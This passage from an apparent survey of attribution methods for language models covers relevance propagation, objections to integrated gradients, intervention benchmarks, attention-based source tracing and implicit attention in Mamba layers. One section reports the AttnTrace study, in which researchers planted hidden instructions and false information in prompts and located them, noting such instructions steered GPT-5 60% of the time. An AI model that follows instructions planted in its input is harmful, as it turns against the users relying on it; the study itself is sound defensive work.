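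The final map still combines the layers through attention tables alone and discards negative effects, so its scores don't add up to the output. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) adds that the method needs access to the model's internals and careful bookkeeping for each component.

Later rules for relevance propagation differ in how they divide relevance between an attention weight and the value vector it multiplies. CP-LRP (2022) gives all of it to the value vector, much like the LSTM rule that gives none to the gates. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of this approach also left out the feed-forward blocks. AttnLRP (2024) gives half to the attention weight and passes that half back through softmax to the query and the key, so words also get credit for their influence on the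 attention weights.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors can make the result depend on the order of multiplication. Suppose the network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it multiplies 2 and 3 first, the inputs 2, 3 and 4 receive relevance of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each input 8 in both cases.

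You et al. also compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP with leave-one-out in BERT on film reviews. CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out, even though it ignores how words affect the attention weights. Ignoring this effect helped most in the middle and late layers. This doesn't show that the effect is small, because deleting a word also changes the weights. You et al. suspect that AttnLRP's approximation of softmax is inaccurate when a deletion makes a large difference. If so, AttnLRP may do worse by estimating the effect poorly than CP-LRP does by ignoring it.

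## Objections to integrated gradients as the alternative, 2018 to 2026

Integrated gradients counts every route from a word to the output, which attention weights don't, but that alone doesn't make its scores a good explanation. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline and of the path from the baseline to the input, and critics have objected to both choices. Others doubt that one number per word can answer the questions people ask about a model.

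### The choice of baseline

In the earlier product x_1 × x_2, word 1 sets an attention weight and word 2 supplies the content. With a baseline of (0, 0), each word scores 0.5 at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (1, 0), the weight starts at its full value and only the content changes along the path, so word 1 scores 0 and word 2 scores 1.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan advised developers to check that the output at the baseline is near zero. This check doesn't help here, because the output is 0 whenever x_2 is 0.

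| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of word 1 | Score of word 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Integrated gradients always gives a score of 0 to a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a blackbird with a black image as the baseline. The black pixels all score 0, even if the model uses them to recognize the bird. This rarely happens for text with an all-zero baseline, because hardly any entries of a trained word vector are exactly 0.

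Researchers have tried averaging the scores over several baselines, such as a black and a white image, or a sample of training images. This reduces the effect of any one baseline, but researchers still have to choose which baselines to average. In the example, averaging over (0, 0) and (1, 0) gives 0.25 and 0.75, which is no more correct than the other splits.

A better reply is that the baseline defines what the input is compared with. Lu and colleagues asked only about a noun's grammatical number, so the midpoint between "boy" and "boys" was the obvious baseline. But someone who asks only which words mattered hasn't specified a comparison, and the mathematics doesn't determine one.

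Even supporters of the method consider the choice of baseline unsolved. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, applies integrated gradients between the layers of a network and compares two baselines, zero and the average activation over a dataset. A layer that receives the previous layer's average usually doesn't output its own average, so the scores no longer add up from layer to layer. A baseline of zero can cause the same problem, since a sigmoid turns 0 into 0.5.

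### Inputs that correspond to no text

Another objection is that the scores depend on how the network treats the intermediate word vectors along the path from the baseline to the input. For images, Lundstrom and colleagues describe alternative paths, including one that gradually removes blur from the photograph and one that avoids regions with noisy gradients. A blurred photograph still looks like a photograph, but text has no obvious equivalent of blurring.

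One version of Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoids partly present words. It switches features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages the results over all possible orders, so each word is either present or absent. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan objected in 2017 that this produces combinations of input and baseline unlike anything in the model's training data. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the points on the path used by their own method, integrated gradients.

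Another solution is to train the model on incomplete text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B, a language model that learns to restore masked tokens (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). The share of masked tokens varies from none to all during training, so the model learns what a position without information looks like. BERT also has a mask token, but its training masks only a small share of each text, so a fully masked text is still outside what it was trained on.

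Training with masks makes removing words from Steerling-8B's input a much fairer test. It doesn't fully answer the objection to integrated gradients, because a vector halfway between the mask and a word is still artificial. It also doesn't help with models already trained in another way.

### One function, two reasonable answers

The choice of path affects the attributions even when the baseline is fixed. Suppose a network computes min(x_1, x_2), the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight path between them, x_2 is always three times x_1, so the output equals x_1 and the gradient for x_2 is 0. Integrated gradients therefore attributes the whole output to x_1.

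Shapley values split the credit equally. If x_1 rises first, the output stays at 0 until x_2 rises, so x_2 gets the credit. If x_2 rises first, x_1 gets the credit, so each input averages 0.5. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who raised this example themselves, called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

Each answer suits a different question. Only x_1 limits the output at (1, 3), so raising x_2 further would change nothing. But setting x_2 to 0 would reduce the output to 0, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from x_2's score of 0 that the word could be deleted.

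The scores from integrated gradients can also jump after a small change in the input. Consider min(x_1, x_2), which a network can compute with one ReLU as x_1 − ReLU(x_1 − x_2). At (1, 1.01), x_1 gets all the credit, while at (1, 0.99), x_2 gets all of it. Shapley values barely change between these inputs. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that such jumps can occur in networks with ReLU or maximum operations. They also show that when the gradient varies smoothly, the scores change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

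Shapley values take far more computation. Ten words have 3,628,800 possible orders, and each order takes ten runs of the network, so researchers sample a few orders.

### What the axioms prove

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had a more ambitious defense of their method than its results on examples. They claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input, satisfy four axioms:

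- implementation invariance
- completeness
- linearity, which requires the scores for a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of their separate scores
- a requirement that a feature scores 0 if the function doesn't depend on it

They took the proof from a 2004 paper by Eric Friedman on sharing the cost of a project among its participants.

Lundstrom and colleagues found that the proof doesn't apply to neural networks. In Friedman's setting, an additional demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks have no such restriction, since a word like "not" can lower an output. Without this restriction, the four axioms allow paths that double back.

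For the product x_1 × x_2, some paths can give x_1 a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output. Suppose the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) starts with a loop in which x_1 rises to 1, x_2 rises to 1, x_1 falls back to 0, and then x_2 falls back to 0. After the loop, the path runs straight to (1, 1). The loop adds 1 to the score of x_2 and subtracts 1 from the score of x_1, and the straight part adds 0.5 to each. The final scores are −0.5 for x_1 and 1.5 for x_2, which add up to 1, as completeness requires.

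Adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, fixes this. It requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values toward their actual values. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that, with this axiom, the only remaining methods follow a path without doubling back or average over several such paths. They proved it for smooth functions, then for common ReLU networks under some technical conditions.

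That still leaves many methods, including Shapley values. The 2017 argument for the straight line was that it treats interchangeable features alike, but that requirement only applies when the two features have equal values. A path can be straight in those cases and curved in all others. Lerma and Lucas had pointed out in 2021, as Lundstrom and colleagues note, that such alternatives are easy to produce.

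*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives sets of axioms that single out the straight-line path used by integrated gradients. One set includes proportionality, which requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. This restores the claim that integrated gradients is unique, but only for someone who accepts the further axioms.

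Apollo Research offers a different reason for using a straight path. A hidden layer's activity is a vector, and the choice of axes for describing it is largely arbitrary. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (5, 0) if the axes are rotated to line up with it. The second coordinate is then inactive and should get no credit. A straight path from zero stays on the first axis, so the second coordinate gets no credit for any function. Any other path leaves that axis at some point, and for some functions this gives the second coordinate a score.

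This is persuasive for hidden layers, and for the entries within one word's vector, which have no agreed meaning. It is much weaker for dividing credit among words. The argument needs rotations that mix the vectors of different words, but the boundary between "not" and "good" isn't an arbitrary choice of axes. A path that brings in one word at a time, each in a straight line, is unaffected by any rotation within a word. So the argument can't decide between the equal split and the unequal ones for x_1 × x_2. (Apollo Research's proof sketch also relies on Friedman's theorem, and needs the same repair.)

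### When the scores are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive integrated gradients score does not guarantee that increasing the feature would raise the output, and that a score of 0 does not guarantee that the feature has no effect. Their theorem also covers SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

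Suppose a person uses the scores to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases near its actual value. Let p be the lowest chance of a correct verdict among all the models that rise, and q the lowest among all those that fall. The theorem states that p + q can't exceed 1, which is also what a coin toss achieves. It holds under these conditions:

- The attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity.
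- The question is about changes to the feature within some fixed distance of its actual value, with the other features unchanged.
- The baseline, or at least part of it if there are several, lies outside that range.
- The possible models include functions that behave in either way inside the range and consist of straight pieces outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks qualify, but linear models don't.

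The proof relies on the gap between the range and the baseline. With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at the output for the input minus the output for the baseline, regardless of how the function behaves near the input. The table gives three functions, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0.

| Output near 1 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | As the input rises above 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
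| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| x | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

Two of these functions have the same score but behave in opposite ways, while the third has a score of 0 but is as sensitive as the others. The example extends by linearity to models with many features, because a model may depend on only one of them.

The plain gradient correctly describes how the output responds to very small changes in the input, since it doesn't involve a baseline. For this purpose, the extra information that integrated gradients collects along the path makes the answer worse. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that used Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility rules had no effect on survival. Their theorem shows that this inference is unreliable.

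A worst case may not be typical, so the analysis also covers averages. For the family of functions ax^n − x, with a suitable baseline and the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution, the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each attribution method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with each feature's lowest value. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. The image tests scored single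 pixels, which seldom matter much, and none of the datasets was text.

The theorem doesn't apply to questions about the change from the baseline to the input, which integrated gradients was designed to answer. Completeness is valuable when the total matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan gave the example of a model that sets insurance premiums, where a customer might want to know how each factor contributed to the amount.

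Commenters on Apollo Research's post disagreed about the value of completeness. One saw no need for it and no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline. The reply was that scores without some fixed total hardly count as attributions. Each position makes sense for a different purpose, because dividing up an output requires a total, while predicting the effect of an edit doesn't.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many edited inputs to predict the effect of an edit. If the output never changes faster than the feature, their formula gives a 92% chance that five runs will detect that a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1%. For ten features at once, it takes about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. In 2018, Mudrakarta and colleagues used an approach that takes less computation. They used integrated gradients only to choose which edits to test, and the theorem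 is not an objection to that use.

Attention weights don't satisfy completeness or linearity in general, so the theorem doesn't cover them. But they are no better suited to the task, because they have no sign to show whether the output would rise or fall.

### Disagreement between methods

Neely and colleagues found that integrated gradients and other attribution methods barely agreed with one another in a small transformer. If the methods measure different things, as they do for min(x_1, x_2), some disagreement is unavoidable.

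Retraining a model can also change the scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and the proof has been checked in Lean. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores add up to a total. Suppose two features are correlated, and two equally good models differ in which one they rely on more. A ranking that is faithful to both models has to change between them. A stable ranking, which stays the same, must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the pair unordered.

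Words in a text are often correlated, so a developer who retrains a classifier should expect different attributions even from a perfect method. The variation in attention maps that Wiegreffe and Pinter observed is to be expected for the same reason.

But some disagreement between methods arises because some methods are worse than others. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared how different methods ranked the parts of language models. The methods that did well in its tests produced similar rankings. The gradient methods that did poorly differed from these mainly in how they ranked the feed-forward blocks, and much less in how they ranked the attention heads.

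### Tests by intervention

Arora and colleagues used the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has twelve combinations of tasks, such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each example is a pair of inputs with different correct answers. An attribution method ranks the model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks by their importance for the answer to one input. The researchers then run the model on that input, but replace the activity of all except the top-ranked parts with their activity on the other input. If the ranking is good, the model still prefers the original answer when only a few parts are not replaced.

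The benchmark's main score, CPR, measures how much of that preference survives, averaged over different numbers of remaining parts. A random ranking gets about 0.25. Scores can exceed 1 because some parts work against the answer. Arora and colleagues thought CPR depended too much on cases where most of the model remains, so they added a measure called compactness. It gives more weight to small sets of parts and counts how often the model still prefers the right answer. The table gives averages on the validation examples.

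| Method | Backward passes per task | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient times input | 100–1,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 500–5,000 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 3,000–30,000 | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Expected gradients | 100–1,000 | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| AttnLRP | 100–1,000 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
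| Matryoshka attribution | 500 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Integration made a large difference here when it used enough steps. When the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B had to choose the right name to complete a sentence, integrated gradients scored 0.25 with five steps and 1.37 with ten. An approximation with too few steps can evidently be as bad as a random ranking, so the five points used in the earlier study of reasoning models may not have been enough.

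The advantage of integrated gradients also depends on what it ranks. For individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, integrated gradients averaged 1.47 over eight tasks, and gradient times input averaged 1.49.

Matryoshka attribution learns its ranking. At each training step, it picks a random number of parts to keep, partly replaces the activity of the rest, and adjusts the scores to better preserve the original answer. Arora and colleagues show that after one step of the simplest kind of training, the expected scores match those of a version of integrated gradients that puts most weight on the middle of the path, apart from a constant shift and rescaling. Without learning, the method's CPR was 1.33, about the same as integrated gradients, so the rest of its lead comes from learning.

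They argue that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't affect their method. The scores have no meaningful total, because adding the same number to every score changes nothing. More importantly, the method directly optimizes the task of interest, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended.

Matryoshka attribution's large lead in CPR is partly a result of this, since its training goal is close to what CPR measures. On compactness, ten-step integrated gradients almost matched it, and was ahead, at about 0.94 to 0.83, when the methods ranked the connections between parts instead of the parts themselves. Matryoshka attribution also produces one ranking for a whole set of examples, so it can't replace integrated gradients for explaining the output for a single text.

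Replacing each part separately and measuring the effect, the equivalent of leave-one-out, did no better than integrated gradients. On the test examples, Matryoshka attribution led ten-step integrated gradients by an average of 0.77 in CPR. It led the better version of one-at-a-time replacement, which took 63,000 to 144,000 runs per task, by 0.92. Replacement probably did poorly because some parts can substitute for one another. A direct intervention is therefore not automatically the right standard for judging other methods.

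These results are good evidence that integrated gradients finds parts of a model that matter, but indirect evidence that it finds the words that matter. Intervention tests are also ambiguous, because a model's odd behavior after an intervention may come from a bad attribution, a bad model or the unnatural input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan gave this ambiguity in 2017 as their reason for relying on axioms. This benchmark makes the input less unnatural by using activity from another real input, but it still creates mixtures that the model would never produce by itself.

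### The cost, and what a single score hides

An attention map takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes its attention weights anyway. Integrated gradients with 100 steps takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes for each output explained. For averages over many texts, expected gradients takes much less computation because it uses one random point on the path for each text. In Arora and colleagues' tests, it matched the full method with a tenth of the passes that ten steps require.

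Deleting one word and rerunning the model takes a single extra pass, which is far less compute than integrated gradients needs. Deletion needs more compute than integrated gradients when the task is to measure how each of 1,000 features in one layer influences each of 1,000 features in the next. By the estimate in the comments on Apollo Research's post, removing them pair by pair takes a million runs, while integrated gradients with 20 steps takes about 20,000 forward and backward passes.

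Even exact integrated gradients scores don't show how words interact. Suppose x_1 and x_2 each equal 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is absent. At the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the method gives each word a score of 0.5 for both x_1 × x_2 and (x_1 + x_2)/2. But deleting one word reduces the product to 0 and the average only to 0.5. Accounting fully for such interactions would require the output for every combination of present and absent words, which takes 2^n runs for n words, or just over a million for a sentence of 20.

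Researchers have to split a word's score to see which routes its influence took, as Lu and colleagues did for LSTMs and BERT. Lundstrom and colleagues split the scores for part of an image among a network's internal units. Using a photograph of two traffic lights, they ranked the units of one layer by their contribution to the scores around the right-hand light, then switched off the top 1%. The model's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and the high scores moved to the left-hand light. When they switched off the 1% that contributed most to the scores across the whole image, confidence fell to 0.939 and the scores scattered.

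The unsplit scores would have highlighted the right-hand light without revealing that the model could manage just as well with the other one.

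## Language models since 2023: attention as a signal, and recurrent state again

Researchers have kept working with attention weights in large language models because the weights are easy to obtain. Some change the weights to see whether the model's behavior changes too, and others use them as data for a more reliable score.

### Moving a model's attention

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention that four small language models gave to function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks), which they suspected of relaying context from earlier in a text. They added a constant to each function token's attention score before softmax, in every layer and head. With the largest constant, the average weight on these tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama 3.2 1B.

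GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B didn't improve significantly at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved slightly over short distances and got slightly worse over longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. Llama 3.2 3B got worse, though that result rests on only two runs. Dangal and Shakya concluded that average attention describes a model's processing but doesn't drive it, and that function tokens matter because of what their vectors contain.

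This null result is weaker than it sounds. The 24% increase raised the average weight only from 0.0112 to 0.0139. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase for tokens five positions back, but not at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where the lack of benefit matters most. They also report the outcome as a change in "degradation", which they use for both fading attention and worsening predictions. Because they changed every head by the same amount, harm in some heads could have canceled out a benefit in others.

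They also tested retrieval. Each model read four facts containing invented names and had to rank the right name above the other three. The table gives the results when the right fact was 80 tokens back.

| Model | Fall in average attention between 5 and 80 tokens | Right name ranked first |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 82% | 84% |

The model whose attention faded least did best, as we would expect if fading attention hurt performance, though Dangal and Shakya describe the gap between Llama and OPT as the opposite. Comparing three models of different designs can't establish a cause either way. The results within OPT-1.3B support their view better, because its score rose from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80 while its average attention fell, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

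### Attention to false claims

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) reports a clear link between attention and errors. Nguyen and Salim gave ten open models statements such as "I believe that X" and asked whether the user believes X. The right answer is always yes, but when X is false, the models often judge whether X is true and answer no.

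For the false claims, they measured the share of attention at the last token of the prompt that went to the claim, averaged over heads and layers. In all ten models, this share was higher on questions the model got wrong, and the difference was significant in nine. In Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, for example, the share was 3.8% for right answers and 7.1% for wrong ones. The length of the claims didn't explain the difference.

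To test whether this attention caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim lowered the attention scores from the answer's tokens to the claim's tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 73.9% to 82.4%. When they asked the same model whether the claim was true, its accuracy barely changed (from 80.7% to 79.6%), so it hadn't simply become more inclined to say yes.

In eight of the other nine models, accuracy changed by at most one percentage point, and in Llama 3.2 3B it fell by 2.4 points. Some of these models were already right more than 94% of the time, but Qwen3.5 9B started at 63.2% and reached only 64.1%. A reminder in the prompt that the task wasn't fact-checking helped this model far more, raising its accuracy on false claims from 35% to 87%. The model could answer correctly, but reducing its attention to the claim wasn't enough to make it do so.

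One likely reason is that the intervention closed only the most direct route. The prompt's tokens still attended to one another, so the vectors at other positions still contained information about the claim, as Nguyen and Salim point out. The model could use those vectors to produce its answer.

### Tracing an answer to its source

Attention weights have done better at finding which passages in a long prompt led to an answer. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), Phi-3.5-mini was given a football report and output the distance of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attended strongly to the three distances in the report (27, 21 and 25 yards), but others attended to words unrelated to the answer. Averaging across all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

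Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient:

score of a passage = Σ_heads θ_head × (that head's attention to the passage)

To find the coefficients, they repeatedly blocked a random half of the input and measured how the probability of the model's response changed. They then adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted these changes as well as possible. With 2,000 examples and 32 of these tests for each, this takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

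AT2 consistently did better than plain averaging and the size of the plain gradient in tests on news summaries, question answering and the written reasoning of a language model. It did about as well as a method that performs many deletions for every answer. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) takes a similar approach to images, using the average attention from each of 1,152 heads to predict how the model's output would change if it couldn't attend to a particular region.

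### Why calibration helps

Suppose a model with two attention heads is given a prompt with two passages, and deletion experiments show that the second head affects the answer ten times as much as the first for the same amount of attention.

| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attention from head A (coefficient 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Attention from head B (coefficient 1) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Plain average | 0.35 | 0.30 |
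| Calibrated score | 0.16 | 0.51 |

The plain average ranks passage 1 first because it counts all heads equally, even one that hardly affects the output. A coefficient can correct for a head whose value vectors are usually short, or whose output has little effect on later layers. Deleting a passage also changes the output through every route, so the coefficients can reflect indirect influence if that influence rises and falls with the attention weights. They can't correct for differences within a head, such as a long value vector at one token and a short one at another.

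Scoring passages is also easier than scoring words. In a transformer, the vector at a full stop may hold a summary of the sentence before it. A large attention weight there is misleading if each word is scored separately, but it is still on the right sentence. Much of the mixing of information between words that makes word-level scores unreliable happens within a passage, so it affects passage scores less.

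### Finding planted text

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) used attention in *AttnTrace* to find text that an attacker had planted in a prompt. They observed that attention to a passage concentrates on a few tokens, often full stops, and that the weights on its other tokens are mostly noise. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest weights in each passage.

A second problem is that passages supporting the same answer split the attention between them. Softmax gives equal weights to tokens with identical keys, so if an attacker plants five identical instructions, no copy of a given token can get more than a fifth of a head's attention. Each copy may then look unimportant. AttnTrace draws a random 40% of the passages, computes their scores, and repeats this 30 times. With fewer copies present at once, each gets more attention.

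The researchers planted the texts themselves, so they knew which passages a good method should find. The table gives the share of the five top-ranked passages that were planted, for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Hidden instructions | Seconds | False information | Seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient | 6% | 8.8 | 33% | 1.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 192.1 | 27% | 27.1 |
| Plain average of attention | 77% | 2.1 | 75% | 0.8 |
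| AT2 | 87% | 2.6 | 66% | 1.5 |
| Each passage on its own | 94% | 4.2 | 77% | 2.1 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 21.7 | 95% | 8.1 |

Leave-one-out did badly, probably because the model can still produce the same answer from the other planted texts after one is deleted. Giving the model one passage at a time avoids this, and for hidden instructions it did nearly as well as AttnTrace in a fifth of the time. It should do worse when the model needs two passages together to produce an answer.

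AT2 did worse than plain averaging at finding false information. Wang and colleagues suspect that different heads matter for different tasks, so coefficients learned on one task may not suit another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found that coefficients from a general dataset worked about as well as task-specific ones, but had not tested planted text.

Wang and colleagues also traced answers from closed models such as GPT-5. They couldn't see these models' attention weights, so they used attention weights from Llama 3.1 8B instead. Hidden instructions succeeded against GPT-5 60% of the time, but never after the researchers removed the five top-ranked passages. The method works very well as a forensic tool, but it can't be giving a faithful account of GPT-5's internal processing, because the attention weights came from another model. It evidently finds text that would have a similar effect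 on many models.

### Where attention weights come from

AT2 and AttnTrace take the attention weights as given and don't explain why a head attended to a passage. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace influence between features (recognizable patterns in a model's activity), had the same gap. They held the attention weights fixed, as Jain and Wallace did when they computed gradients in 2019.

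Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a case in which this made the graph nearly useless. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a text about visits to Aunt Sally that broke off after a second "Aunt", and correctly continued with "Sally". The graph showed that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model had attended to that word.

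Their solution relies on the fact that an attention score is a product of two vectors. If the vector on the query side is a sum of features a + b, and the one on the key side is c + d, then, leaving out the head's fixed matrices, the score is

(a + b) · (c + d) = a·c + a·d + b·c + b·d

Each term belongs to one pair of features. In the example, the important heads combined two searches, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues then removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the score calculation in those heads, without changing the content the heads carried. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted typical names for an aunt. This is strong evidence that a word can determine an answer by attracting attention.

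They had to change about 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the remaining heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, a later head starts to. This kind of compensation could also explain why many interventions on attention have little effect.

The method explains scores before softmax, so it explains the weights only in part, since each weight also depends on the scores at other positions. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, include this competition between positions by tracing the causes of the weight itself:

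1. Choose a head and two positions between which it has a large attention weight.
2. Split the vector at one of the positions into the outputs of the earlier components that contributed to it.
3. Split each output further, along the directions to which the head's queries and keys respond.
4. Use integrated gradients to score how much each piece contributed to the attention weight.
5. Remove the pieces in order of their scores until the weight falls below a threshold.

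The removed pieces cause the attention. Repeating the procedure for the heads that produced these pieces gives a circuit for a single prompt: a network of components and links. In one test task, Gemma-2 2B had to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The average circuit had 87 components and 215 links, compared with 688 components and 7,086 links for an earlier version of the method.

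Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each link and tested whether the descriptions fitted the link's strongest examples better than random ones. They did for 63% of the links in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and only 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. Many causes of attention therefore have no description in words, and the problem may be worse in larger models. The links cover only the causes of attention, not the content that the heads then move.

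### The return of recurrent layers

Transformers removed the recurrent state and the memory cell, the two routes that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan named in their 2017 objection. Many recent language models have brought back something similar. An attention layer stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. A recurrent layer compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size, which saves memory but loses detail, as *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) explains. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) reports that models built only from such layers still do worse than transformers at retrieving information from long texts, so developers usually keep some attention layers.

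The resulting hybrids include Alibaba's Qwen3.5, IBM's Granite 4.0-H, NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and Moonshot's Kimi Linear. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) gives the numbers of layers for several of them.

| Model | Attention layers | Recurrent layers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16 | 48 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 10 | 30 |
| Granite 4.0 (1B and 7B) | 4 | 36 |

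*Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) mentions a model with hundreds of billions of parameters that has one attention layer for every seven recurrent ones. In the hybrid version of *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), the attention layers cover only a window of nearby tokens, and the recurrent layers store the longer history. An attention weight in such a model cannot fall on a token outside the window, however important the token is.

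In its simplest form, a recurrent layer of this kind computes

S_t = a S_(t−1) + k_t v_t

y_t = q_t S_t

where S_t is the state after word t. The layer adds the word's content v_t to the state with a strength of k_t, and the decay a sets how much of the old state remains. The query q_t then reads the state to give the output y_t. In real models, k_t, v_t and q_t are vectors and S_t is a table of numbers.

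With a = 0.95, a word's contribution to the state shrinks to 0.95^20, or about 36%, after 20 steps and to about 1% after 90. The layer has no softmax and computes no attention weights, so attention maps don't show what the word contributes through this state.

The first equation closely resembles the one for an LSTM's memory cell, with the decay a in place of the forget gate. In Mamba, a widely used design from 2023, the decay also varies from word to word, so the model can keep some content much longer. But an LSTM computes its gates partly from the previous recurrent state, while a Mamba layer computes the decay, k_t and q_t from its input alone.

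### Attention maps for layers without attention

This difference makes it possible to calculate something like attention weights for a Mamba layer. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives

y_t = Σ_j (q_t × a^(t−j) × k_j) v_j

The output is a weighted sum of the contents of all the words so far, and the part in brackets is the implicit weight of word j. For a word 20 steps back with k_j = 2 and a query of 0.5, the weight is 0.5 × 0.36 × 2 = 0.36. If the query were −0.5, the weight would be −0.36. Unlike ordinary attention weights, implicit weights can therefore be negative, and they don't have to add up to 1.

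In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) derived these weights for Mamba, replacing a^(t−j) with the product of the individual decays. The result is exact for a given text, but unwieldy. A small Mamba model for images produces 384 tables of weights in each layer, one per channel, while a comparable transformer produces three, one per head. Ali and colleagues averaged the tables over the channels and combined the layers with attention rollout. In another version, they multiplied the averaged weights by gradients, so that the map depends on the chosen answer.

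They tested the maps by masking parts of photographs, as Chefer and colleagues had done for transformers. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve.

| Map | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Implicit weights, averaged | 17.3 | 34.0 |
| Implicit weights with rollout | 18.8 | 41.9 |
| Implicit weights with gradients | 16.6 | 39.6 |

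No version did best in both tests. Ali and colleagues also applied the method to Mamba language models on multiple-choice science questions and got results similar to those for transformers of about the same size.

Implicit weights reveal a route that ordinary attention maps leave out, but they share most of the weaknesses of attention weights. A Mamba block mixes neighboring tokens before the recurrent step and multiplies the result by another gate afterwards, and the implicit weights include neither operation. The weights also show how strongly word j counts in the sum, but not how other words influenced the decay or the query. Ali and colleagues are also concerned about the computing resources required, because the number of weights grows with the square of the text's length, which recurrent layers were designed to avoid.

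Other methods start from the same equations or follow the whole computation:

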